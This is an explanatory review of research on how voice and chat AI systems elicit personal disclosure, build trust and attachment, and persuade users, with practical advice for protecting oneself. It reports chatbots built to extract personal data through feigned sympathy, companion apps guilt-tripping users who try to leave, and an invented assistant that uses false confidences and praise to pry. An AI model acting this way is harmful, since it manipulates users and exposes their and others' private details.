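Lee (2021) reports in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* that students wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions the more the chatbot had confided in them. Both groups that heard confidences also wrote more about their feelings than the group that heard none. These gaps widened in the second half of the study. But the students did not reliably give more factual information. Raters scored the factual detail in their answers at 1.42 on average with no confiding and 1.65 with the most, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about sixteen. One student in the group that heard no confidences said that talking to the chatbot was like answering a survey every day.

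A system that confides in people also seems more trustworthy to them. In *My Name is Alexa. What's Your Name?* (2024), Saffarizadeh, Keil and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with text and voice assistants they had built. People saw more human qualities in an assistant that shared something about itself and asked for the same in return. Those who saw it as more human also trusted it more, both in their reasoned judgement and in how they felt about it. The evidence for this second finding is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign people to see a machine as human. In *You Go First* (2023), a smaller experiment with 86 people, a chatbot that confided seemed more empathetic and earned more trust, but people did not see it as any more of a friend. Someone who checks only for feelings of friendship may therefore miss the effect.

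The same technique can be useful. *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* (Park, Park and Seo) describes a program that shares its own worries before asking students about theirs. Students who used it named the causes of their stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping. Whether opening up is a good idea depends on what the person gains from it and who else receives the answers.

### One question at a time

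People filling in a form can see all the questions at once and leave any of them blank without seeming rude. In conversation, questions come one at a time and each seems to follow from the last answer, so declining one means interrupting an exchange that was going well. Speech probably makes this harder, because not answering leaves an awkward silence. The questions can also be less spontaneous than they seem. Valli, in *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews*, describes interview systems that make up follow-up questions from what a person has just said while still working through a fixed questionnaire.

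The largest test of questioning used text chatbots. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to type to one of several chatbots. An ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details. The others asked often, in one of three ways: directly, after helping with the person's request, or while offering sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and promises of confidentiality.

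The two plainer chatbots collected the most information, but they also made people wary, and many participants lied to protect themselves. The researchers compared participants' answers with records from the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of those, 33 had talked to one of the plainer chatbots and only four to the sympathetic one, which asked for personal details about as often.

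The sympathetic chatbot collected less personal information than the plain ones but much more than the ordinary chatbot, and people trusted it as much as the ordinary one. Zhan and colleagues call this strategy the most effective, which is true only if accuracy and a lack of suspicion matter more than quantity. It is the most worrying of the three strategies for a listener, because people noticed little to defend themselves against. One participant said the conversation "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information".

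Over 90% of people who talked to the prying chatbots gave some personal information, compared with 24% of those who saw a voluntary form offering a more personalised chat in return. More than 80% responded to every request in conversation, while 6% completed the whole form. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the power of conversation, since participants were paid to chat and could ignore the form and still do what they were paid for. The details they gave most often were also fairly mild, such as age, hobbies and country. Still, anyone deciding whether to answer a voice's question can consider whether they would give the same information on a form.

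### Names, praise and expert titles

A human name suggests there is somebody to talk to, and people may respond with the goodwill they would give a helpful person. Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, tested this by having 180 people imagine asking an assistant which chocolate to buy for a dinner party. Some got the answer from "Charlie" and others from "the virtual assistant".

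People worried less that Charlie would interfere with their freedom to choose (3.48 out of 7, compared with 4.02 for the nameless version). They also liked the recommended brand more (4.44 compared with 4.11). Both effects are fairly small (d of about 0.3). The name made no difference to their worries about privacy or security, and if anything they were slightly more aware that a brand might have paid for the recommendation. So a name seems to make an assistant's advice feel less intrusive, but this experiment gives no evidence that a name alone gets people to reveal personal information. Participants also only imagined the situation.

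Praise makes people feel good about the exchange, and praise for an answer rewards them for giving it. After "Thank you for being so open", a guarded answer feels like a step backwards. The best-known experiment on computers and praise is *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave feedback as text. Some knew that its compliments had nothing to do with how well they were doing. They still felt better and liked the computer more than people who got neutral feedback, and their responses were similar to those of people who thought the praise was sincere.

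Of all the moves, praise has the weakest evidence that it draws out personal information. Fogg and Nass's experiment is almost thirty years old and measured liking rather than self-disclosure. Ravichander and Black said researchers had yet to study praise at scale in spoken systems. Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot validated people's feelings but also did several other things, so nobody can say how much the validation contributed.

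Presenting an AI assistant as an expert should matter more, because people have good reasons to tell doctors things they would not tell a shop assistant. A doctor can use the information to help and has a duty to keep it confidential. An AI assistant that calls itself a specialist gives the impression that it can help, but it may not have a duty of confidentiality.

Wienrich, Reitelbach and Carolus (2021), in *The Trustworthiness of Voice Assistants in the Context of Healthcare*, had forty people, nearly all students, answer the same 21 spoken questions about their sexual health from an Amazon Echo speaker. The written introduction and the device itself described the device as a specialist tool to half of them and as a general one to the rest. People rated the "specialist" 3.21 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the "generalist" 2.63. The difference was medium-sized (d of about 0.64), but with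 so few people it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The two groups also gave similar ratings of the device's expertise, so the labels had not worked as intended. When the researchers regrouped participants by how expert they thought the device was, those who thought it more expert also trusted it and the companies behind it more. This second comparison is much weaker evidence, because a person inclined to trust the device would probably rate its expertise highly too.

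*The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which presents a course to help people protect their privacy, cites an experiment as showing that a health-expert role makes people more willing to disclose sensitive data. That may well be true, but the experiment can't show it because it measured trust and didn't compare how much people revealed. Either way, it is sensible to find out whether a qualified person is behind an expert title and who will receive the user's answers.

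### Whether more words means more secrets

In *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, a study in the journal Survey Practice, Valli (2026) compared 252 interviews led by an AI. One group spoke their answers, another typed, and a third could choose. Spoken answers had more than three times as many words as typed ones (236% more). But the groups gave similar ratings for their willingness to open up, how easy the interview was, and how empathetic the interviewer seemed. Most people (55%) would rather have used text, for comfort and privacy.

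Spoken answers were about three times as long as typed ones but covered only 28% more themes. If a hundred typed words touched on ten themes, the matching spoken answer would run to about 336 words and touch on roughly thirteen. Much of the extra length would be elaboration, repetition and the ordinary padding of speech. Covering more themes also doesn't necessarily mean revealing more personal information, since an interview about kettles can cover plenty of themes without anyone saying anything private.

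Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026) came closest to testing candour directly in *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*. They asked 155 people to report their health habits by voice or by text. People who spoke gave less flattering accounts of their desirable habits, which suggests that some of those who typed were embellishing their answers. Reports of undesirable habits did not differ significantly. The researchers also found signs that people feel less in control when speaking, and that this might lead them to admit more, but that finding rests on an indirect statistical analysis.

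Speaking probably draws out somewhat more content and slightly less flattering answers, but with no clear increase in embarrassing admissions. In Lee's text experiment, confiding similarly produced more words and more feelings but no reliable increase in facts, so word count is a poor measure of lost privacy.

Even if a long spoken answer is mostly padding, it leaves more room for an unplanned detail, such as the name of a school or the week a house will be empty, and a single detail like that can matter more than everything else in the answer. In Valli's study, people who spoke said much more than those who typed but felt no more open. Either they gave away little that was private, or they gave away more without noticing, and it isn't possible to tell which from their ratings.

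A recording can also contain information that the speaker never put into words, such as a cough, a tired voice or a child in the background. Markus and colleagues point to Amazon patents for detecting signs such as coughing and exhaustion and using them to personalise recommendations, for example by suggesting cough drops. The patents show that someone at Amazon considered this method, but not that the company uses it.

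### Feeling safe with a pleasant voice

A human-like voice may also make people worry less about where their words go. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a 2026 study in which Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and had less intention of giving it up. Human-likeness was not directly linked to perceived risk, so enjoyment seemed to connect the two. The link also grew stronger as people felt more comfortable.

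The survey can't establish the headline's claim that the design causes people to disregard risks. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which checks how well a proposed chain of causes fits people's answers, but other chains can fit the same answers. Someone who never worried about security may enjoy the assistant more, and someone pleased with a purchase may rate everything about it favourably. The researchers didn't give one group a human-like voice and another group a flat one. A survey of current users would also miss people who had already unplugged their assistant over security worries.

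Voice shopping research has found a similar pattern with similar limits. Dolan (2024), in *New study shows how human-like qualities of voice assistants influence shopping habits*, describes a University of Zaragoza study in which people heard Alexa, Google Home or Siri read product reviews. Those who found the assistant more human-like felt safer using it to shop, and those who felt safer were more willing to buy through it and recommend it. The finding depends on how human the assistant seemed to each listener, which the researchers didn't assign; they randomly assigned only which assistant people heard. People can also feel safe using an assistant whose payment system isn't secure.

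The chocolate experiment by Voorveld and Araujo gives some reason for doubt, since it did vary the channel. People worried most about security when the recommendation came from a smart speaker (5.14 out of 7), and less when it came as a voice (4.37) or text (4.66) on a phone. A voice alone evidently doesn't put people at ease, and the device it comes from may matter more. But the people who heard a voice were played only one short synthetic clip, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a voice people enjoy every day would gradually make them less careful.

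In a survey of 449 people reported in *Assessing How the "Humanness" of Smart Voice Assistants (SVAs) Drives Consumer Satisfaction* (2025), those who saw their assistant as more human also felt more in control of it. This is also a correlation, but if it holds, feeling in control is a bad reason to skip the privacy settings.

### Deciding what to keep back

Limits on what to share are easiest to set before the conversation starts, when there is no question to answer. Someone shopping for a kettle might decide to mention the price, capacity and weight, but nothing about their health or household. Details such as passwords, account numbers, the dates when a house will be empty, and other people's medical problems are worth keeping out of any casual conversation with a voice AI. No trial has tested this habit with voice AI. The argument for it is that each detail seems harmless when a friendly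 voice asks for it, so a person who decides case by case will tend to share it.

During the conversation, the listener can watch for a return question, such as "What about you?" or "Who's it for?", after the system compliments them or says something about itself. Before answering, they can consider whether the answer would change what the system does for them. If a kettle recommendation depends on how much weight the person can lift, the question is reasonable. If it doesn't, they can say "just the kettle, please" without hurting anyone's feelings. Some of Zhan's participants gave false answers instead, which is harmless when shopping but a bad idea with a system that gives medical or financial advice.

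After a conversation, it helps to check what the system kept. An assistant may store an audio recording, a written transcript and a separate memory, which is a list of facts it uses in later conversations. Deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the others, so each setting needs checking. Companies also change these settings. In March 2025, Amazon removed an option that had let owners of some Echo speakers avoid sending their recordings to its servers. The memory list is the most useful record to check because it summarises in a few lines what the user disclosed over a long conversation.

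Typing is often better for sensitive matters, because people can reread a message and remove details such as a clinic's name before sending it, and nobody else in the room can overhear. But the operator still receives whatever is sent, and the chatbots that sought personal information in Zhan's experiment all used text, so typing protects only people who reread before sending. Results from Grau and colleagues also suggest that people typing to a symptom checker may be tempted to make their answers look better, for example by inventing an exercise routine, and the system will then give worse advice.

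### A light kettle for somebody's mother

Suppose Owen asks a retailer's voice assistant for a kettle that is easy to lift. The assistant replies, "I'm Clara, and that's such a thoughtful thing to look for." It has given a human name and a compliment, and so far Owen has revealed only what he wants to buy.

"I'm hopeless before my first cup of tea," the program goes on. "Who's the kettle for?" The program has never drunk tea, so it is sharing a false confidence before asking Owen a question in return. Owen says the kettle is for his mother, who has arthritis in both hands.

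"She's lucky to have you," says the assistant, praising Owen for having answered. "I specialise in kitchen safety, so can I ask whether she lives on her own?" The claim of expertise makes the follow-up question sound like part of a professional assessment. Owen says she has lived alone since his father died in the spring, but that he goes round every Tuesday. The assistant recommends a one-litre kettle for £45.

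The recommendation may be good, but the retailer now also has a record that an elderly woman with arthritis lives alone, was recently widowed, and has a visitor on a particular day. Owen would never have typed all that into a search box, and his mother had no say in whether he shared it.

The question about living alone is the hardest to judge. Someone who lives alone might need a kettle that switches itself off, so there may have been a decent reason for asking. Owen could have asked for that feature instead. A request at the start for a kettle "under a kilo when empty, with a wide handle and automatic shut-off" would have given the assistant everything it needed. He can still open the memory settings that evening and delete what is stored there about his mother.

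## Checking for attachment over weeks of use

Owen's conversation about the kettle lasted a couple of minutes, but his mother, who lives alone, could talk to the same assistant every morning for years. If she slowly grew attached to it, she would have to compare one week with another to notice. Listening for tone or prying questions wouldn't help, because no single conversation would show the change.

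The main evidence on whether a voice makes such attachment more likely comes from a four-week trial of ChatGPT by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that people who talked to ChatGPT ended up less attached to it than people who typed, but the differences were very small and depend on an awkward comparison.

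### How the trial worked

Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The two voices used the same technology and differed only in a written instruction to the model. For the engaging voice, the researchers began the instruction with "You are delightful, spirited, and captivating" and told the model to reflect the user's emotions. For the neutral voice, they told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient" whatever the user's mood. The text group used ChatGPT with its ordinary personality.

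The researchers also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people talked about whatever they liked. Others received a daily prompt, either personal (for example, what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (for example, how to reduce waste at home). The three modes and three types of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Those numbers include only the 981 people who completed the trial, out of 2,539 American adults who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent very few messages or used the wrong mode. Losing over 60% of the participants weakens the random assignment, since an annoying voice may have driven more people out of one group than another. It also removed many of the people least likely to become attached, because they didn't keep using the chatbot.

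The trial measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

- Loneliness, from 1 to 4, averaged eight statements such as "I feel left out".
- Socialisation, from 0 to 5, averaged six questions about how many relatives and friends the person had heard from, could confide in or could ask for help.
- Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, averaged five statements about needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it.
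- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, averaged eleven statements about compulsive use, such as losing sleep over the chatbot or failing to cut down.

Few people had much of a problem at the start. After the first week, average scores were 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both near the bottom of the scale.

### Slightly less attachment with a voice

The main analysis compared people's final scores, adjusting for their starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. In the table, a minus sign means a lower score. The last column shows the difference in score associated with one standard deviation more of daily use, or about 2.7 minutes, judging by the published statistics.

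| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | About 2.7 more minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialisation (0–5) | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Fang and colleagues report statistically significant differences between voice and text for every outcome except socialisation. But even the largest, −0.11 for emotional dependence, is tiny. The group's average would fall by that much if eleven people in every twenty lowered one of their five answers by a single step, say from 3 to 2, and nobody changed anything else. For loneliness, the neutral voice's −0.04 is equivalent to about one person in three changing one of eight answers by one step.

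The voice may not have caused even these differences. The text version had a different personality and was the most emotional of the three. In an automated rating, 47% of its messages showed empathy, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, and that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them, as the Dutch recipe experiment also suggested.

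The timing of the questionnaires could also hide an effect. The researchers took their starting scores for dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. If people became attached to a voice within days, the starting scores would already include that attachment, and the analysis would adjust for it.

### What changed with longer use

People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and in touch with fewer people. Two of these patterns were stronger with the neutral voice than with text. The neutral voice's advantage over text in problematic use disappeared at about eight minutes a day, and people who used it for longer scored worse than text users. At about eleven minutes a day, neutral-voice users scored 0.10 lower on socialisation and 0.03 higher on problematic use than text users who spent the same amount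 of time.

The engaging voice showed no such reversal. Its heavier users also scored worse than its lighter users, but the gap between the engaging voice and text stayed nearly the same. According to the paper's abstract, the advantages of voice diminished at high usage, but this describes the neutral voice much better than the engaging one.

"Heavy use" in this trial was modest. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about people who talk to a voice AI for two hours every evening.

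The study also didn't assign people to use the chatbot for longer, so the extra minutes may not have caused the worse scores. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that people with fewer social contacts at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more. Someone going through a bad month might well talk to the chatbot more and see friends less, without either causing the other.

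### The trouble with holding time constant

People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, compared with 4.4 for text, so the researchers adjusted for time. But if a voice makes people stay longer, the extra time is part of its effect, and the adjustment leaves that part out. Similarly, a study of whether bigger plates make people gain weight would miss the effect of eating more if it held constant how much people ate.

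The adjustment also compares different kinds of people. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice but well above average for text, so at that level the analysis compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who might have become more dependent in any mode. And the researchers had to estimate typing time from the messages, so they didn't measure time in quite the same way for text and voice.

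A rough calculation can include the effect of extra time. People with the engaging voice spent 1.8 minutes a day longer than people with text. If extra time causes dependence to rise at the rate in the table, this adds about 0.07, which shrinks the engaging voice's advantage from −0.11 to about −0.04. The neutral voice's advantage shrinks from −0.07 to about −0.03. With the extra time included, there is still no sign here that a voice made people more dependent, but the apparent benefit nearly disappears.

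The statistics also give reason for caution. Fang and colleagues ran another model using the scores from every week, and neither voice differed reliably from text on any outcome. The table behind the main result also lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, when the figure should be slightly below 981, the number of people. The calculation would produce 4,896 if it counted each person five times. If it did, the margins of error should be more than twice as wide. The lower dependence among people using the engaging voice would probably remain after this correction, and the link between longer use and dependence would still be clear, but the loneliness results and the neutral voice's reversal could easily be due to chance.

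The most defensible conclusion is that, over four weeks of mostly brief use, talking instead of typing did not make people noticeably more attached to the chatbot. Time spent with the chatbot predicted attachment better, although it may be a symptom of attachment rather than a cause.

### Why voice conversations look more emotional in ordinary use

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT by choice. They ran automated classifiers, programs that look for signs such as affection or a wish for support, on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. In a preliminary set of nearly 400,000, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

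The trial found no such pattern among people who were assigned a voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. This explanation is sensible, but choosing a voice for company may still be an early sign of attachment, whatever effect the voice itself has.

Emotional use was also very unevenly spread. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never showed signs of it. For some signs, a few people in the top tenth showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. An average can therefore look reassuring while a few people are in difficulty. In the trial, the tenth of participants who used the chatbot longest were most often in the group given the engaging voice and no set topic, which is the condition most like talking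 to a companion at home.

### Attachment after the novelty fades

Recent research suggests that regular use of a voice assistant may help older people feel less lonely. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 291 older adults who lived alone with an AI smart speaker. Those who used it often were less lonely two months later. In another study, 50 older people with chronic pain used voice-assistant routines twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell among those with an enhanced version. These results are encouraging but weak, because the first study did not assign people to use their speakers often and the second had no group without a voice assistant. Many voice studies are also far too short to detect attachment. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 80 older adults tried a voice system at home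 for three days.

The best experiment on how attachment develops used text, so it doesn't show how a voice would affect it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, then had 2,028 British adults chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warm versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. The conversations didn't detectably improve their psychological or social health.

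Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also see in addictions. The comparison may be a little strong for a gap of 6 points, especially since much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. But the pattern does suggest that enjoyment is a bad guide to attachment. Someone who likes the chatbot less than they used to may take that as proof that they aren't hooked, when it may be a warning sign.

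People may also start turning to an AI instead of a friend without feeling dependent on it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the four-week ChatGPT trial. They found that people came to prefer discussing personal problems with an AI, and became less inclined to discuss them with other people, but only if their conversations had turned personal. Yet in the original analysis, people assigned personal topics had slightly lower dependence scores than those who chose their own. The dependence questionnaire may therefore miss a shift from confiding in other people to confiding in an AI.

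The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and did not examine voice separately. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made the chatbot a bigger part of their daily lives at the start used it more for companionship a year later and confided in it more. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people in person had lower well-being. This indirect link between use and well-being was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. Because chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being were all measured at the same time, unhappy people may have withdrawn first and then talked to the chatbot more.

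Not every study finds a problem. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports that 52 people felt no more dependent on AI after repeated friendly chats with it than after keeping a journal. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, but those who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. That survey can't establish causes either, but it gives a reason to distinguish enjoying an AI's company from needing it.

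### "Before you go"

Some companion apps make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Their research used only text.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short chats on six popular companion apps and end each one with a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional appeal to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the AI complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss or said it needed them. In others, it demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or refused to let the user go. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these appeals, so a companion app can work without them.

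The researchers then tested the appeals on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the AI replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent more than a dozen times as many messages. The other appeals kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. These are large relative increases, but none adds much more than a minute, and people said goodbye only because the researchers told them to.

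People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. "One more thing" made them curious, while the pushier appeals made them angry enough to send short replies. Of those who replied to an appeal, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured the AI or offered to come back later, much like the students who were kind to a computer tutor.

The "one more thing" appeal worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on attachment. It is also the appeal people are least likely to hold against an app. In a further experiment, people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but were no more inclined to stop using the app.

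A spoken appeal might be harder to ignore, since the voice can sound hurt and the listener hears it before they can hang up, though De Freitas and colleagues didn't test this. Either way, the simplest defence is to end the session without answering. If the AI had something useful to add, the user can ask for it the next day.

### A weekly check

Someone who regularly talks to a voice AI can keep a short record based on the trial's questionnaires. It takes about five minutes and works best on the same day each week, because it is hard to compare this month with last month from memory.

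| What to write down | How to measure it | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | The phone's screen-time report or the app's history | A rise over three or four weeks with no practical reason |
| Contact with people | How many friends and relatives you saw or heard from | A lasting fall, or cancelling plans to talk to the AI |
| Unease without it | How a day without the service felt, from 1 (no trouble) to 5 (very uneasy) | A 4 or 5, or a score that keeps rising |
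| Failed attempts to leave | How often you meant to stop but were still talking ten minutes later | Several times a week, or trying to cut down and failing |

To answer the question about unease, people need to spend a day without the service, since they may not know how they would feel until they try it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which disruption to an established AI companion caused feelings of distress, rejection or loss. It also helps to note who the person told first about a problem that week. The results from Shi and colleagues suggest that who people tell first could change before they feel dependent.

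These warning levels are judgements, because no trial has tested this check and Fang and colleagues did not identify a point at which use becomes harmful. Minutes are the easiest sign to count but probably the weakest on their own. In the ChatGPT trial, time spent accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how people's social contacts changed. A person practising Spanish may talk for an hour a day and be well. A 4 or 5 for unease deserves more attention, since the trial's participants scored so low on dependence, but even that could reflect one bad day.

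Two measures that worsen together for several weeks are better evidence of attachment than one high number. A reasonable response is to set a daily limit for two weeks and arrange to see somebody in the time this frees up. If the person keeps exceeding the limit, is losing sleep, or is hiding how much they use the service, they should talk to a doctor or someone they trust.

Suppose Owen's mother goes from using the assistant five minutes a day to twenty. If she still rings her sister, and a day without broadband only meant looking up a recipe in a book, she may simply enjoy cooking with it. If she has stopped ringing her sister and was restless on the day without broadband, Owen has reason to be concerned, even if she still uses it for only five minutes a day.

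## Who is more easily swayed

Owen's mother, who is elderly, widowed and living alone, may be easier for a voice to influence than he is, but the research gives little reason to be sure. Most of what researchers know about differences between listeners comes from experiments designed to test something else, in which they also asked about people's personality or habits and looked for patterns afterwards. These patterns are correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be lonely or agreeable. In the phone-call experiment, women's opinions moved somewhat more than men's. For other traits, researchers have more evidence about who trusts a machine than about who changes their mind.

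### Loneliness and attachment style

The link between loneliness and seeing human traits in gadgets seems to extend to voice assistants. *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults* (Zhong and Ma, 2022) cites research in which lonelier older people were more likely to perceive a voice assistant as human. Their loneliness also fell as they saw it as more human, so a carer who discourages this may take away something that helps them.

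Attachment style is a person's lasting pattern in close relationships, such as how much they worry about being abandoned. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who tended to get strongly attached to others were lonelier at the end. This result was exploratory and concerned loneliness, not persuasion.

There is fairly good evidence that lonely people see machines as more human-like than other people do, but hardly any that they are easier to persuade. They may talk to an assistant for longer, which would give it more chances to influence them, but this is an inference.

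### Agreeable people and frequent users

The most detailed recent evidence on personality comes from a text chatbot, not a voice. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 British adults read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that used the same points with everyone to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they repeated the decision and the rating.

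Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. A plain assistant was enough to change people's decisions, and adding praise and emojis, or references to the person's job and hobbies, did not make more people switch. With either addition by itself, people's confidence in the experts was about 7 points higher than with the plain assistant.

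Agreeable people, who tend to be warm and cooperative, and conscientious people, who tend to be organised and careful, trusted the assistant more than others did. But neither trait predicted how far someone's confidence in the experts moved, and agreeable people were slightly less likely to switch to the assistant's side. Yazan and colleagues suggest that agreeable people stuck with the experts. If so, an agreeable person with no expert to defer to might well defer to the assistant instead. One experiment is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that agreeable people are easily swayed.

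Frequent chatbot users also trusted the assistant more, but they were no more likely to be persuaded or to switch. Zhong and Ma found a similar link between trust and habit among older adults. Those who used digital devices every day rated a voice assistant's ability at 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.63 among those who never used them, although the second group had only 11 people. Use might build trust, or people who trust technology might use it more.

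### Knowledge of AI

Participants in the flood-barrier experiment also rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items. Those who claimed more knowledge had less trust in the assistant's competence. Their confidence in the experts changed about as much as other people's, and they were more likely to follow the assistant when they decided again. A rough conversion of the published statistics gives someone with average self-rated knowledge who had approved the budget about a 56% chance of switching, compared with about 65% for someone who trusted the assistant equally but rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher.

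People who trusted the assistant less were not harder to persuade. Trust is an opinion about the speaker, and an argument can change a listener's view even if they think little of its source. Owen may consider a retailer's assistant rather stupid and still accept that a full two-litre kettle is too heavy for his mother, because he can judge that for himself.

The protection that AI knowledge could provide by lowering trust is small. One standard deviation more AI knowledge went with 0.137 standard deviations less trust in the assistant's competence, and one standard deviation less trust went with a shift in confidence that was 0.196 standard deviations smaller. Multiplying the two gives a protective effect of about 0.027 standard deviations, or less than one point on the 100-point scale. Other differences in how knowledgeable people behave could easily outweigh that. For example, they might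 overrate their ability to judge the advice, or use the assistant's arguments without thinking highly of it. Yazan and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test them.

Results from other text experiments are mixed. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 American adults dealt with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or promoted a hotel. Neither experience with AI, expertise in it, prior trust nor knowledge of persuasion strategies reliably predicted who gave in. Each step up in expertise went with 10% lower odds of being persuaded, but the margin of error ran from 33% lower to 20% higher, so expertise could still offer useful protection.

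PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment in which people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less swayed by politically biased chatbots. About half of those who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they were swayed as much as those who didn't.

These results may differ partly because self-ratings measure confidence as well as knowledge. Yazan and colleagues cite research that tested people's knowledge of AI objectively and found that those who knew less were more receptive to it, but receptive people aren't necessarily easier to persuade. Knowledge may help a little, but it is not a reason to consider oneself safe.

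### Assistants with a similar personality

*Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (Snyder, Mendu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people believe a voice assistant more when its personality resembles their own. The study used 401 people and voices that sounded either extroverted or introverted. Some participants got a voice at random and others chose one of five. The researchers told a third group that each person's voice had been matched to their personality, but actually assigned the voices at random, so only some people got a similar one. Everyone then heard the assistant answer questions about COVID-19 with false information.

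The paper's abstract reports that unvaccinated participants who changed their minds about vaccination after hearing misinformation from a similar assistant moved towards vaccination, against what the assistant had told them. Press accounts make this result hard to follow. The summary in Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* states that 38% of unvaccinated participants changed their minds after hearing the misinformation, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had worked.

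The 38% also includes people whose assistant was not similar to them. According to NJIT, the New Jersey university where Snyder works, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those 41 had heard a similar voice. NJIT also says that half of the unvaccinated people in the "personality-matched" condition changed their minds. If both figures describe the same people, 25 of 50 changed their minds after hearing a similar voice, compared with 16 of 58 (28%) after hearing a different one. The gap is 22 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18, so the real difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 40 points.

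The researchers think people listen more carefully to a voice like their own and so notice the attempt to persuade them. They had expected the opposite and want someone to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The published accounts mention that participants gave their vaccination status beforehand, but not whether they gave their intentions, so some of the 41 may already have been planning to get vaccinated. Everyone heard misinformation, so there was no group to show how many would have said yes without it.

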